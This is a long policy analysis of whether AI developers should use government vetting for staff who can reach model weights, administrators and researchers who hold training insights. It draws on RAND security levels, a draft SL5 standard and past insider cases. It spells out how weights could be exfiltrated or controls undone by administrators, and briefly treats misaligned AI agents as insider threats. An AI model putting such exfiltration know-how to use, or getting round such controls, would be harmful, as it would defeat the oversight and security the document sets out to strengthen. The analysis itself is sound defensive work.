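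Snowden's case shows why the amount of material taken is a poor measure of harm. US officials said his disclosures exposed intelligence sources and methods. His defenders say he revealed abuses, and federal appeals courts later found that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which he had exposed, was unlawful. Most of what he took has never become public, so outsiders cannot determine how much harm it did.

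The damage in the Ding case is also disputed. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four others connected to the case, and said that his company had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft. A court ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, but that amount does not measure what a rival could have gained from designs for an AI supercomputer.

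In these cases, an insider's rank was a poor guide to the damage they did. Hall was a teenager when he began passing on the design of the plutonium bomb. Teixeira was 21 and held a low military rank, yet he could read reports written for senior commanders. An AI developer that chose whom to vet by seniority would include Levandowski but might leave out Ding.

### Who had access beyond their duties?

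Alzabarah, Snowden and Teixeira could all open material that their work did not require. All three had jobs keeping systems running, which often come with broad permissions. Abouammo had a different kind of job but also looked up data without authorisation. Their employers could have reduced the risk by limiting what each account could open, or by having someone else review unusual searches. Teixeira's supervisors did notice, so a firmer response might have been enough.

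If the allegations against Alfozan are true, he had no permission to be in the room. His job mattered mainly because it let him into the building. A receptionist, a cleaner or a visiting contractor could have planted the same device, so vetting only people with access to model weights or research code would not have addressed the risk. Locking the door and searching the room regularly would protect against all of them and cost much less than vetting everyone with a badge.

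Ding, Levandowski, Fuchs and Hall are harder cases for an employer because they took material that their work gave them reason to see. Google had already applied a need-to-know rule to the files Ding copied. A stricter rule might have reduced the files he could reach, but he needed to know how the chips worked to write software for them. The argument for government vetting is strongest for jobs that require dangerous access, where the employer has to rely more on monitoring and on its judgement of the person.

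The four people in government work had all passed government vetting, because their jobs required it. Their cases show that a cleared person can still betray an employer, but not how often that happens. The table could not include people whom a government turned away. The five people at technology companies had no known government vetting, but they also did different work under different controls, so comparing them with the other four cannot show whether vetting would have prevented any of the thefts.

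## Do the people who can reach the model weights need clearances?

None of the insiders in the known cases took model weights, so the argument for vetting people who can reach the weights has to be based on what their access would let them do. One employee may be able to copy all the weights, while another can only query the model. Government vetting makes most sense for people who can copy the weights, approve a copy or carry one out of the building. For a researcher who can get only small results out of a secure system, a limit on outgoing data protects the weights better than a clearance would.

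### Four kinds of access

The table sorts types of weight access by what a hostile person with that access could take. The limits in the last column come from RAND's benchmark for SL3, the first of its security levels meant to stop insiders.

| Kind of access | What a hostile holder could take | RAND's limit at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | The whole model | 20 people |
| Running any code beside the weights | The whole model, unless something restricts what leaves the system | 100 people on a system with limited output; 50 on an isolated network |
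| Fine-tuning or inspecting the model through a restricted interface | Research results and knowledge of the model, but not the file | People with a concrete need; no figure |
| Querying the model | Answers, which could help to train an imitation | No limit on people; a limit on the rate of queries |

A researcher who is allowed to run any program on the machine that holds the model weights can write one that reads the weights and sends them out, perhaps disguised as ordinary results. RAND warns that even a function that returns a single number from the model is unsafe, because a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. Popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights. At a company that still uses such tools without further controls, an interpretability researcher should be grouped with the people who can copy the weights.

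RAND describes a restricted interface that lets researchers work on a model without giving them its weights. It has two functions. The first runs the model forwards on a researcher's input and returns the output of the final layer. The second runs it backwards and returns gradients, the numbers that show how a change in the input would affect the result. Together they support a good deal of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A hostile researcher could still train a hidden fault into the model, and limits on copying would not prevent that.

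Someone who can only query the model can collect its answers and use them to train another model, a technique known as distillation. Customers can already do this with a released model, so vetting employees would achieve little. An unreleased model is a harder case because only insiders can query it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs among the things to protect, but limiting the number of queries addresses the risk more directly than requiring a clearance for everyone who can query the model.

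### How RAND's levels reduce access

At SL2, the entire relevant development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may keep copies on separate servers. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and nobody can read the file over an ordinary connection. Researchers can use functions that the security team has checked for weaknesses that would let someone extract the weights. They can also run their own code on a system that limits how much data comes out, or work freely on an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. Several people, including a senior one such as the chief information security officer, must approve any full copy, for instance one for a new data centre. Permissions expire, so a researcher who moves to another project does not keep her access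 by default.

At SL3, the company does the vetting. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft, weight custodians would be rescreened less than half as often.

SL4 enforces the most important limits in hardware. The weights sit in a physically separate system, and cables or similar equipment limit the total data leaving it to a small share of the weights' size. RAND gives 5 per cent a year as an example and says the figure needs more research. Every connection passes through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, which would end much of the free experimentation that SL3 permits. Any change to the code that controls access waits at least a day so that colleagues can see and block it. Even two people acting together cannot reach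 the machines without someone else's approval.

RAND also recommends confidential computing at SL4. With this technique, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only code that the company has checked and signed. In 2024, experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for weight security, but it was not yet ready for everyday use.

At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except where the company needs them to serve customers, and someone supervises every visitor to the machines. RAND's overview of this level asks for protection equivalent to what the government requires for compartmented Top Secret information. In government, that would include a clearance for each person with access. But the only personnel measure the overview adds at SL5 is protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. It leaves open whether a weight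 custodian should hold a clearance.

The experts disagreed about how small the group with access should be. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the group shrinks to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces make the choice easier. If a researcher can do her work through a restricted interface, the company can keep her on the project without giving her access that would let her steal the model.

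### Inside a weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues develop these ideas into a design for a "weight enclave", a closed-off part of a network that already has no outside connections. The enclave holds the weights and every system that needs access to them. Each enclave occupies a single building. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability work take place inside it, while experiments that AI models design and run take place elsewhere on the network.

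A researcher can send into the enclave only programs that the company has tested and signed, and its chips cannot run anything else. The draft bans interactive coding there, so she cannot open a session and try one command after another. When a program finishes, its results leave over a connection whose hardware limits the flow of data.

Signatures alone would not stop several individually harmless programs from leaking the weights together, for instance if each reported a different piece. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible remedies, which are to make the hardware check the order in which operations run or to allow only larger blocks of code that the company has verified as a whole. The cap on outgoing data is valuable because it still works if these measures fail or nobody notices the theft.

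The cap makes it difficult to move an entire model to another building, which the company will sometimes have to do. The draft would have the company use encrypted drives for this. Anyone who controls both a drive and its key can get around the cap, so the company again has to rely on people.

Its main protection at that point is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a sensitive operation. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company could give each person only part of the necessary key, or use an approval system that blocks the operation until both agree. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation especially important because private vetting has limits against a sophisticated adversary, so the second person in effect makes up for what the company cannot find out about the first.

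An enclave would not automatically reduce the number of people who need the top grade, SenL-5. The March 2026 draft of the standard allows only people at SenL-5 to enter secured rooms unescorted, and it applies this rule to every place from which staff can use the wider network. A researcher who never touches the weights would therefore need either SenL-5 or an all-day escort at that grade. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the standard in June and now asks for vetting in proportion to a person's unescorted access to the enclaves themselves. This is a better fit for protecting weights, provided that the rule about rooms changes to match.

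### How slow must the connection be?

The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap, but simple arithmetic gives a rough one. Suppose again that the file is 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). The thief may not need all of it. A compressed copy that keeps only 4 bits of each number can still perform well, and in models built from many specialised parts, a quarter of the file might be enough to be dangerous. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful amount is at most a tenth of the file, which here means at most 200 GB.

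| Limit on outgoing data | Data that can leave in a year | Time to take 2,000 GB | Time to take 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion bits a second, a fast ordinary connection | About 3.9 million GB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 5 per cent of the file a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 100 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 per cent of the file a year, RAND's example for SL3 | 20 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
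| 400 kilobytes an hour, another SL3 example | 3.5 GB | About 570 years | 57 years |

If a stolen model is worth having for about a year before better ones overtake it, theft becomes impractical once less than 200 GB of data can leave in that time. That is about 51,000 bits a second, slightly less than the top speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that the thief fills the whole connection all year and nobody notices. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection to avoid notice would need 20 years to take 200 GB under the 5 per cent limit.

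The cap has to apply to all users together. RAND also suggests a personal allowance of 1 GB a month for perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, a single researcher would need almost 17 years to remove 200 GB, but a hacker who had taken over all 50 accounts would need four months.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly damage that work. How much a limit interferes depends largely on what the system is for. A research system that returns charts and test scores could manage with 100 GB a year. Under the same limit, a public chatbot with 100 million users could send each of them only about 1,000 characters a year, less than a page of text.

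A company that sells access to its model therefore has to keep some copies behind a much looser limit, and people who can reach those copies still pose a risk however secure the research enclave is. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a different case, in which a developer is close to automating AI research and its best model is more valuable for research than for sale. Their cap also depends on the model being much larger than the results researchers need. RAND concedes that limiting the output rate might no longer work if small models became dangerous enough to need protection.

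### What the developers have published

Developers' public commitments to protect model weights have been weakest for the people with the most access. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for its most capable model of the time. They included two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. Shortly beforehand, Anthropic had amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined the standard, so that it no longer covered insiders compromised by a state or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request more access to them. The standard still covered ordinary employees who tried to steal a model, but not the insiders best placed to succeed. Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version in February 2026.

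Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer that follows the recommendation for the misuse category could still have no defence designed to stop its own staff.

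OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the weights stored on its research systems, and that its network let data out only to approved destinations. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the SL5 draft, although Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. None of the three companies appears to have committed to government vetting for people with weight access.

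How well a published control works depends on the company's willingness to put up with it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

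The complaints centred on code and research documents. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, according to the five people, so anyone who could open it could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of material may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. A court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

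OpenAI replied that the shared repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The story's sources are anonymous, and OpenAI disputed how sensitive the shared code was more than how many people could read it. If OpenAI's reply is accurate, the story is evidence of weak protection for research secrets but provides little evidence about the people who can reach the weights.

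A company may be slow to build the limits that would make clearances less necessary. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is too tense for AI leaders to give up speed for security. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join a new security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

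### Would a clearance still help if nobody could copy the file alone?

Clearances would matter less if a company built all of these limits. To illustrate roughly how much less with invented numbers, suppose the company has 20 weight custodians, each with a 1 in 100 chance of secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. If any custodian can copy the weights alone, there is about an 18 per cent chance that the service has someone who can do it. If copying takes two custodians, the chance that the service has at least two is about 1.7 per cent.

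If government vetting halves the risk from each person, the company's overall risk falls from 18 to about 9.5 per cent without the two-person rule, and from 1.7 to about 0.4 per cent with it. Under the rule, vetting removes far fewer percentage points of risk but a larger share of it, about three-quarters instead of about half. The rule therefore weakens the case for clearing many people, but leaves a reasonable case for clearing the few who give the approvals.

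The example overstates the protection a two-person rule gives because it treats the custodians as independent. An intelligence service that had recruited one custodian could ask him which of his colleagues was short of money. He might not need an accomplice if a busy colleague approved the theft, thinking it was routine maintenance. The US standards agency NIST, whose rule on dual authorisation the SL5 draft adopts, advises organisations to consider rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

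A clearance can miss someone who is later recruited under false pretenses. RAND points out that recruiters can hide their work for a foreign state and invent a cause to suit the target. A custodian who thinks her company is too secretive might hear from someone who claims to be campaigning for openness. Investigators looking for debts and foreign ties could have found nothing wrong with her, and she might never learn whom she had helped. The two-person rule is more useful here because her colleague would also have to believe the story.

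Sabotage is another reason not to rely on copying limits alone. The SL5 draft aims to keep models intact and available as well as secret. Someone who fine-tunes a model could damage it without copying it, so a company that feared sabotage might want that person vetted even if theft were impossible. Independent testing of the altered model would also help, although it might miss a well-hidden fault.

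The SL5 Task Force has not decided whether the custodians need government vetting or only thorough company screening, and it is developing both options. It thinks a partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority, while companies could adopt the private system on their own. Government vetting looks like the better defense against a state's top-priority operation for people who can approve a full copy of the weights or handle the drives that carry one, because a private investigator cannot search intelligence files for a link to a foreign service.

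A company that lets researchers run any code alongside the model weights has to trust every one of them with the whole model. It could seek clearances for them all, but it would need a government sponsor and would still be relying on that trust. If it restricted what their programs could send out, it would no longer have to trust most of them with the model. It would still have to trust the people who sign the code, set the cap on outgoing data and manage the keys, because they could undo the restrictions for everyone else.

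## Should infrastructure and security administrators be vetted first?

Privileged administrators, the people who can change systems, permissions, keys or logs, are probably the best group for government vetting to start with. There are usually few of them, and many could undo the restrictions that let a company leave most of its researchers unvetted. Before vetting begins, the company should identify these administrators and remove any powers they don't need. Identifying them takes more than checking who is allowed to open a file, because other people may be able to edit that access list or reach the file by changing another part of the system.

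### What each kind of administrator could defeat

An identity administrator can add an account to the access list or take over one already on it. Help-desk staff may have a weaker form of this power. If they can replace an identity administrator's lost login device, they can also give a replacement to an impostor. Some accounts that read model weights belong to programs, so it also matters who controls those accounts.

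An administrator who manages encryption keys can defeat the encryption on a model's weights. In a well-run system she never sees the key, which stays inside a tamper-resistant device, but she decides which accounts and machines may use it. She would still need the encrypted file to steal a model, but she might be able to destroy one with her control of the keys alone, because the company could not read its own weights if she deleted every copy of the key.

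Cluster administrators manage the thousands of linked machines that train and run a model. They control the software that assigns jobs to machines and the software that separates virtual machines sharing one physical computer. A model normally has to be unencrypted in memory while it runs, and someone who controls the host computer can often read that memory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that would block such access whatever software the host runs. In March 2026 they noted that the isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host's processor. Chip makers need years to add such features, so cluster administrators will probably keep some of this access for a while.

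Build engineers turn source code into working programs, and a digital signature then certifies that a program is the approved one. If someone tampers with the build system, the company signs the tampered program, and colleagues who review the source code see nothing wrong. Russian intelligence had to break into SolarWinds, an American software company, to do this, but an insider who ran the build system would already have had access. The company's signed updates in 2020 carried a hidden back door to as many as 18,000 customers.

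A log administrator who has no way to access the weights could still help someone else steal them by deleting the record of a transfer or exempting one machine from monitoring.

Administrators also control physical access. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Whoever programs the badges can let in an unauthorised person. The SL5 draft would require two authorised people to be present in the most secure rooms at all times, so a rogue employee would never be alone with the machines. It would also make the company's chief security officer or site security manager responsible for certifying those rooms. That person could accept a badly built room or sign an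 exception without logging in to a sensitive system.

### Counting indirect access

A company can find all these people by drawing an access graph, with a point for each person, account and system, and an arrow wherever one could take control of another. It starts at the weights and follows the arrows backwards until it finds no new points. Everyone it reaches has direct or indirect access to the weights. The company also adds anyone who could switch off a safeguard, such as the log administrator.

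Take an invented company where five people may read the weights. The table counts each person once, even if they hold two roles.

| Group | What a member could do | People | Running total | Could one member get the weights alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised readers | Read the weights | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Identity administrators | Add an account to the list of readers | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Cluster administrators | Read the memory of machines running the model | 8 | 17 | Yes |
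| Build and signing engineers | Get a tampered program approved | 5 | 22 | Yes |
| Help-desk staff | Take over an identity administrator's account | 5 | 27 | Yes, in two steps |
| Key administrators | Let another account use the decryption key | 2 | 29 | No, they also need the encrypted file |
| Log administrators | Hide someone else's theft | 2 | 31 | No |
| Physical-access staff | Let someone into the machine room | 5 | 36 | No, the drives are encrypted |

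The access list has five names, but 36 people could obtain the weights or weaken a safeguard protecting them, and 27 of those 36 could obtain the weights without a colleague's help.

The company can shorten the list of people to vet before vetting begins. Suppose it requires a second person to approve each change to the list of readers and a second engineer to approve each signed program, and stops the help desk from resetting administrators' logins. Fourteen people would then lose the ability to act alone, leaving the five readers and the eight cluster administrators. But if two people run the new approval system and either could switch it off, the total rises from 13 to 15.

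A real graph would be much larger and would change every time someone joined a team or wrote a new tool, so software would have to maintain it. The graph would also miss any route that nobody had recorded, such as an old backup account. The count is still a better basis for deciding whom to vet than a list of job titles, because two people called "infrastructure engineer" may have very different powers.

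### Security staff and the files they keep

Security and insider-threat staff may have few permissions on the systems that hold the models. They are dangerous mainly because they know which transfers trigger an alarm, how much a person can copy without triggering one, and whom the company already suspects. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, searched the bureau's case system for his own name to see whether colleagues suspected him.

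They also hold sensitive files on their colleagues. The insider-threat programme in the SL5 draft would bring together staff from information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources. NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, recommends using personnel records because long-running discontent and conflicts with colleagues sometimes come before insider crimes, but warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns. A foreign intelligence service would want the same records because they may show which engineers are in debt or angry at their managers, and one corrupt analyst could give it a list of people to approach.

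Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry's recruitment of insider-threat specialists, notes that corporate security teams have no veto over the business. Their findings can still lead to dismissals. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. A hostile investigator could use that influence to protect an accomplice or direct suspicion at an innocent colleague.

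Federal rules treat vetting and auditing as sensitive work in their own right. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* classes as critical-sensitive the jobs of deciding who gets a clearance and, where the potential damage is exceptionally grave, handling completed background investigations. It does the same for investigating or auditing the other jobs on the list, if the investigator's neglect could do exceptionally grave damage. An auditor can therefore get the same grade as the administrator she audits. The SL5 draft grades jobs by access and might miss an analyst who works only with personnel files, so an AI developer would do better to follow the federal rule here.

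Even after vetting, these staff would still need limits on what they can see. The company could give investigators access to files one case at a time, have another team review their searches, and send any case about the security team to an outside firm.

### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

AI companies are already recruiting people whom the government has vetted. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before. These figures count hires by the job they took, so they don't show how many had worked in intelligence.

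According to Constantin, OpenAI has hired people from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs monitoring its employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI advertised for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years of relevant experience and a US security clearance. The investigator would use system logs, forensic evidence, access records and interviews, and earn a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, the company had advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

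A previous clearance means that a government agency once investigated the person and found them eligible. It also suggests that they are used to strict rules about handling information and reporting foreign contacts. The new employer doesn't learn what the investigators found, because the government keeps the file. An expired clearance also provides no evidence about the years since it lapsed. A current clearance is better evidence because the government keeps checking the holder, but they can keep it only while an agency has a reason to sponsor them.

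The rules for American nuclear power plants suggest how quickly vetting goes out of date. According to the eCFR text, a worker who has been away for 30 days or less needs only a few basic checks to regain unescorted access. After more than a year, the worker must also take a new psychological assessment. After three years, the plant must vet the worker from scratch. By that standard, a new hire who left the CIA in 2022 would count as unvetted today.

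Someone with a current clearance can still be a security risk. Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow, and Snowden and Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances while they maintained systems. A company short of candidates may be tempted to accept a clearance instead of running its own checks. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent whom Ma quotes, says demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

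### How the government treats privileged users

Nuclear plants are a useful precedent because their staff are mostly private employees and the law requires vetting even for those who need no security clearance. The plant's owner decides who gets access, based partly on an FBI criminal-record check. Everyone with unescorted access takes a psychological test, and colleagues are trained to report worrying behaviour. The owner repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years.

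The eCFR text requires more vetting for some jobs, including network administrators, IT staff who secure the plant's networks, security managers, and anyone who can grant others access. It also covers armed guards, reactor operators and the people who search for contraband. A psychologist or psychiatrist must interview all of them at the start, and the owner must repeat their criminal and credit checks within three years and their psychological assessment within five. If a check is overdue, the owner must withdraw the person's access until it is done.

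This list may change. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing detailed security requirements with broader performance goals. The proposal, NRC's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), covers both access authorisation and cybersecurity. An AI regulator that copied the current rules could be adopting a model that the NRC is abandoning.

The Pentagon vets a broader group of staff at the companies that provide its cloud computing. InfusionPoints (2026), a security consultancy, says the latest edition of the Pentagon's guide, V1R7, makes a Tier 3 investigation, the kind that supports a Secret clearance, the baseline for provider staff with system access. The requirement applies to three of the Pentagon's data categories, two of which cover unclassified information. Under the guide, staff with system access broadly count as administrators, so InfusionPoints expects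 Tier 3 to reach much of the operations, engineering, security and support workforce, including contractors.

The nuclear approach would require closer checks on the invented company's identity, cluster, key and log administrators, and probably on whoever programs the badges. The Pentagon's approach would add the build engineers, the help desk and perhaps hundreds of engineers who can log in to a production machine but could not reach the weights from it. A wide rule is safer where nobody has drawn an access graph, but a company that has one can justify a shorter list. Drawing one is much like following InfusionPoints' advice to record each person's access pathway and the control that governs it.

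### What could replace vetting?

Temporary privileges are the cheapest alternative to vetting. An administrator requests a power for a specific task, and it expires afterwards. If he needs the power for four hours a week, a hacker who steals his login at a random moment has a 1 in 42 chance of finding the power active. Vetting doesn't protect against such a hacker, because it screens only people who apply for the job. A patient hacker would wait for the power to become active, and a dishonest administrator would invent a task, so temporary privileges work best when a colleague has to approve each request.

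When duties are split between teams, a thief needs an accomplice. If one team manages keys and another manages storage, neither can produce a readable copy alone. This is hard to arrange at a small company, where the same three people may run everything. Even a large company will want one engineer who can fix the whole system during an outage. The emergency accounts that provide this access belong on the access graph, because they often bypass every other rule.

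Independent logs go to a system that a different team runs and nobody can edit. They deter people who expect to be caught and care about it, but they would do less to deter an agent who planned to leave the country before anyone read them.

Rotation makes collusion harder and gives a replacement the chance to notice what a predecessor hid. But it also increases the number of people who have held dangerous powers. If four posts change hands every year, 12 people will have held them after three years, and all 12 will know how the system works.

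Compulsory leave comes from banking, where US supervisors advise banks to keep staff in sensitive posts away from their duties for two consecutive weeks a year. Many frauds need regular attention and come to light when the fraudster is absent. Compulsory leave would not expose a theft of model weights that takes one night. But if a limit on outgoing data forced the thief to leak the model slowly over many months, someone would have to keep hiding the transfers, and two weeks without access might reveal the theft.

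These measures restrict what administrators can do or make it easier to catch them, but only vetting might reveal a hidden tie to a foreign intelligence service before someone gets that power. How often it would do so is unknown, and the published advice on insiders at AI companies rests on little specialist evidence. Two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its study of weight security were insider-threat specialists. It would therefore be sensible to adopt the cheap technical measures in any case and reserve vetting for people who would still have great power with those measures in place. In the invented company, those people would include the cluster administrators and the two people who run the approval system.

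### The case for starting here, and the objections

A government office could investigate the invented company's 31 people with indirect access far sooner than it could investigate a research department. A bad decision about one of them could also do more harm than a bad decision about most researchers, since one cluster administrator can undo a restriction that applies to everybody. Agencies already know how to grade these jobs because they resemble administrators' jobs in government. Strict rules would also hinder this work less than research, which depends more on the free exchange of ideas.

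One objection is that many administrators don't work for the developer. A cloud provider's engineers may control the host computers, and a contractor may staff the help desk. If the government vetted only employees, a developer could shorten its list by outsourcing, without reducing the risk. The remedy is to define the group by what people can do, as the Pentagon's guide does when it includes contractors and vendors. This makes the scheme harder to run, since the developer may not know who these people are, but leaving them out would defeat the scheme's purpose.

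Automation makes vetting harder because scripts and AI agents increasingly do the work of administrators, and no government can run a background check on them. Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned or compromised AI model as a distinct form of insider threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to it. Treating each agent as a point on the access graph can partly address this. Anyone who can change an agent's instructions or approve its permissions has indirect access to whatever it can reach, and vetting can cover those people. The agent itself needs narrow permissions and human approval for any irreversible action. As agents take over more of the work, fewer people will need vetting, but each of those people will have more control.

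Critics could also say that a foreign intelligence service would use a short list of vetted administrators to choose whom to recruit. Hackers stole the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people from the U.S. Office of Personnel Management in a breach disclosed in 2015, so the government cannot promise to keep such a list secret. If being on the list doubled a person's chance of being recruited and vetting halved it, the risk to the company would be unchanged.

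The extra attention is probably smaller than that, because a capable intelligence service can already identify many administrators from job adverts and online profiles. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors before its November listing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. For administrators under that kind of pressure, the initial investigation may matter less than continued checks, a duty to report approaches, and someone in government to call when one happens. The company should also make sure that no one can steal the model by recruiting a single administrator.

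## Can vetting protect secrets that researchers carry in their heads?

Unlike an administrator's access, which a company can quickly revoke, a researcher's knowledge of how to train a model can't be taken away. Government vetting may keep some spies out of the group that knows an algorithmic insight, and it may identify people whom a foreign state could easily pressure. It does little about careless talk or researchers who change jobs, and nothing about a rival who has the same idea. Vetting is therefore worth considering for a fairly small group of researchers who know a great deal, but the company must first limit how many people know that much.

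### What makes an insight hard to protect?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily a thief can get an insight: its size, the number of people who need it, the places that hold it, and how much of it outsiders can work out for themselves.

A short idea is harder to protect than a large system because one person can remember and repeat it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets are worth $100 million and amount to a few lines of code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against espionage, so he had a reason to stress their value. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,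 is one of the most valuable ideas in the field and takes a few minutes to explain to an expert.

The risk grows when more people need to know a secret to do their work. A few researchers can keep the design of a future model to themselves, but a technique that speeds up every training run has to reach the engineers who run the machines. An AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may widen the group further by showing an insight to staff who don't have permission to open the original.

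The same insight often exists in several places. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so a thief can copy the code, take the document or talk to one of those people. Outsiders can also learn some insights by using the product. Anyone who tries a reasoning model can see that it works through a problem in text before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

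How much a thief would gain also depends on whether the insight works on other models and machines. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, and notes that some other advances also help only at that scale. A small laboratory might gain little from stealing such an idea, but a large company or a state would gain much more, and a state can also plant or coerce an employee.

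The other is shelf life, or how long an insight stays valuable before someone else finds it or a better method replaces it. OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, according to the online post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* The press reported on a project called Q* in November 2023, but rivals did not have the method. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025. Vetting might have helped protect the method during those ten months, but once customers could use the model, vetting could have protected only the details.

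### A two-sentence idea and a training pipeline

Suppose a developer has two secrets. One is an idea for training models with 20% less computing power: "Train on the hardest examples last, and halve the size of each weight adjustment when you reach them." The other is a training pipeline, the software that prepares the data, coordinates thousands of chips and recovers when some fail. The figures in the table are invented.

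| | Two-sentence idea | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100 characters | 40,000 lines of code, or about 1.6 megabytes |
| People who know it | 60 | 12 can open all of it; 80 more know a part |
| Visible from outside | No | Very little |
| Usefulness elsewhere | Works in most training runs | Needs months of work to fit other machines |
| Shelf life | Six months | Two years |
| Quickest way to steal it | Ten seconds of conversation | A file transfer lasting a few minutes |
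| Best control apart from vetting | Tell fewer people | Restrict and record copying |

The pipeline is too long to pass on in conversation. Reading it aloud at five seconds a line would take about 56 hours. A thief would have to copy the file, which gives the company a chance to block the transfer or at least record it.

The limit on outgoing data that protects model weights would not protect the pipeline, however. At 51,000 bits a second, a rate that makes stealing a large model impractical, a thief could send out the whole pipeline in about four minutes. The company would need other controls, such as narrow permissions on the code and a ban on removable drives.

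A thief who gets the pipeline still has to make it work. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that running a stolen model is not that hard, but using it to develop the next one is much harder because its makers optimised it for their own machines. A reader commented on the post about insiders that someone who passively reads a laboratory's information learns less than someone who can run experiments there. A rival might therefore prefer hiring one of the 12 engineers to stealing the code.

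Such an engineer could also pick out the ten design choices that save the most computing power and explain each in a sentence or two. Engineers may be able to memorise the most valuable parts of the pipeline, even though the whole is too big to memorise. This is a good reason to vet the 12 engineers, even if the company has excellent controls on copying.

Protecting the two-sentence idea depends more on trust, because any of the 60 people who know it can repeat it and no technical control can stop them. Sixty investigations would be a lot of work to protect one idea for six months, but the same people would probably learn later ideas, so the vetting would cover those as well. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of them need to know such things. If 15 researchers could test the idea and everyone else could use a finished tool without seeing how it works, only 15 people would need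 vetting.

### What worried RAND's experts?

RAND published its study of insights in July 2026, but most of its evidence comes from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in writing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and looked at published cases. The experts judged which methods each class of attacker could use and how well the defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where the draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

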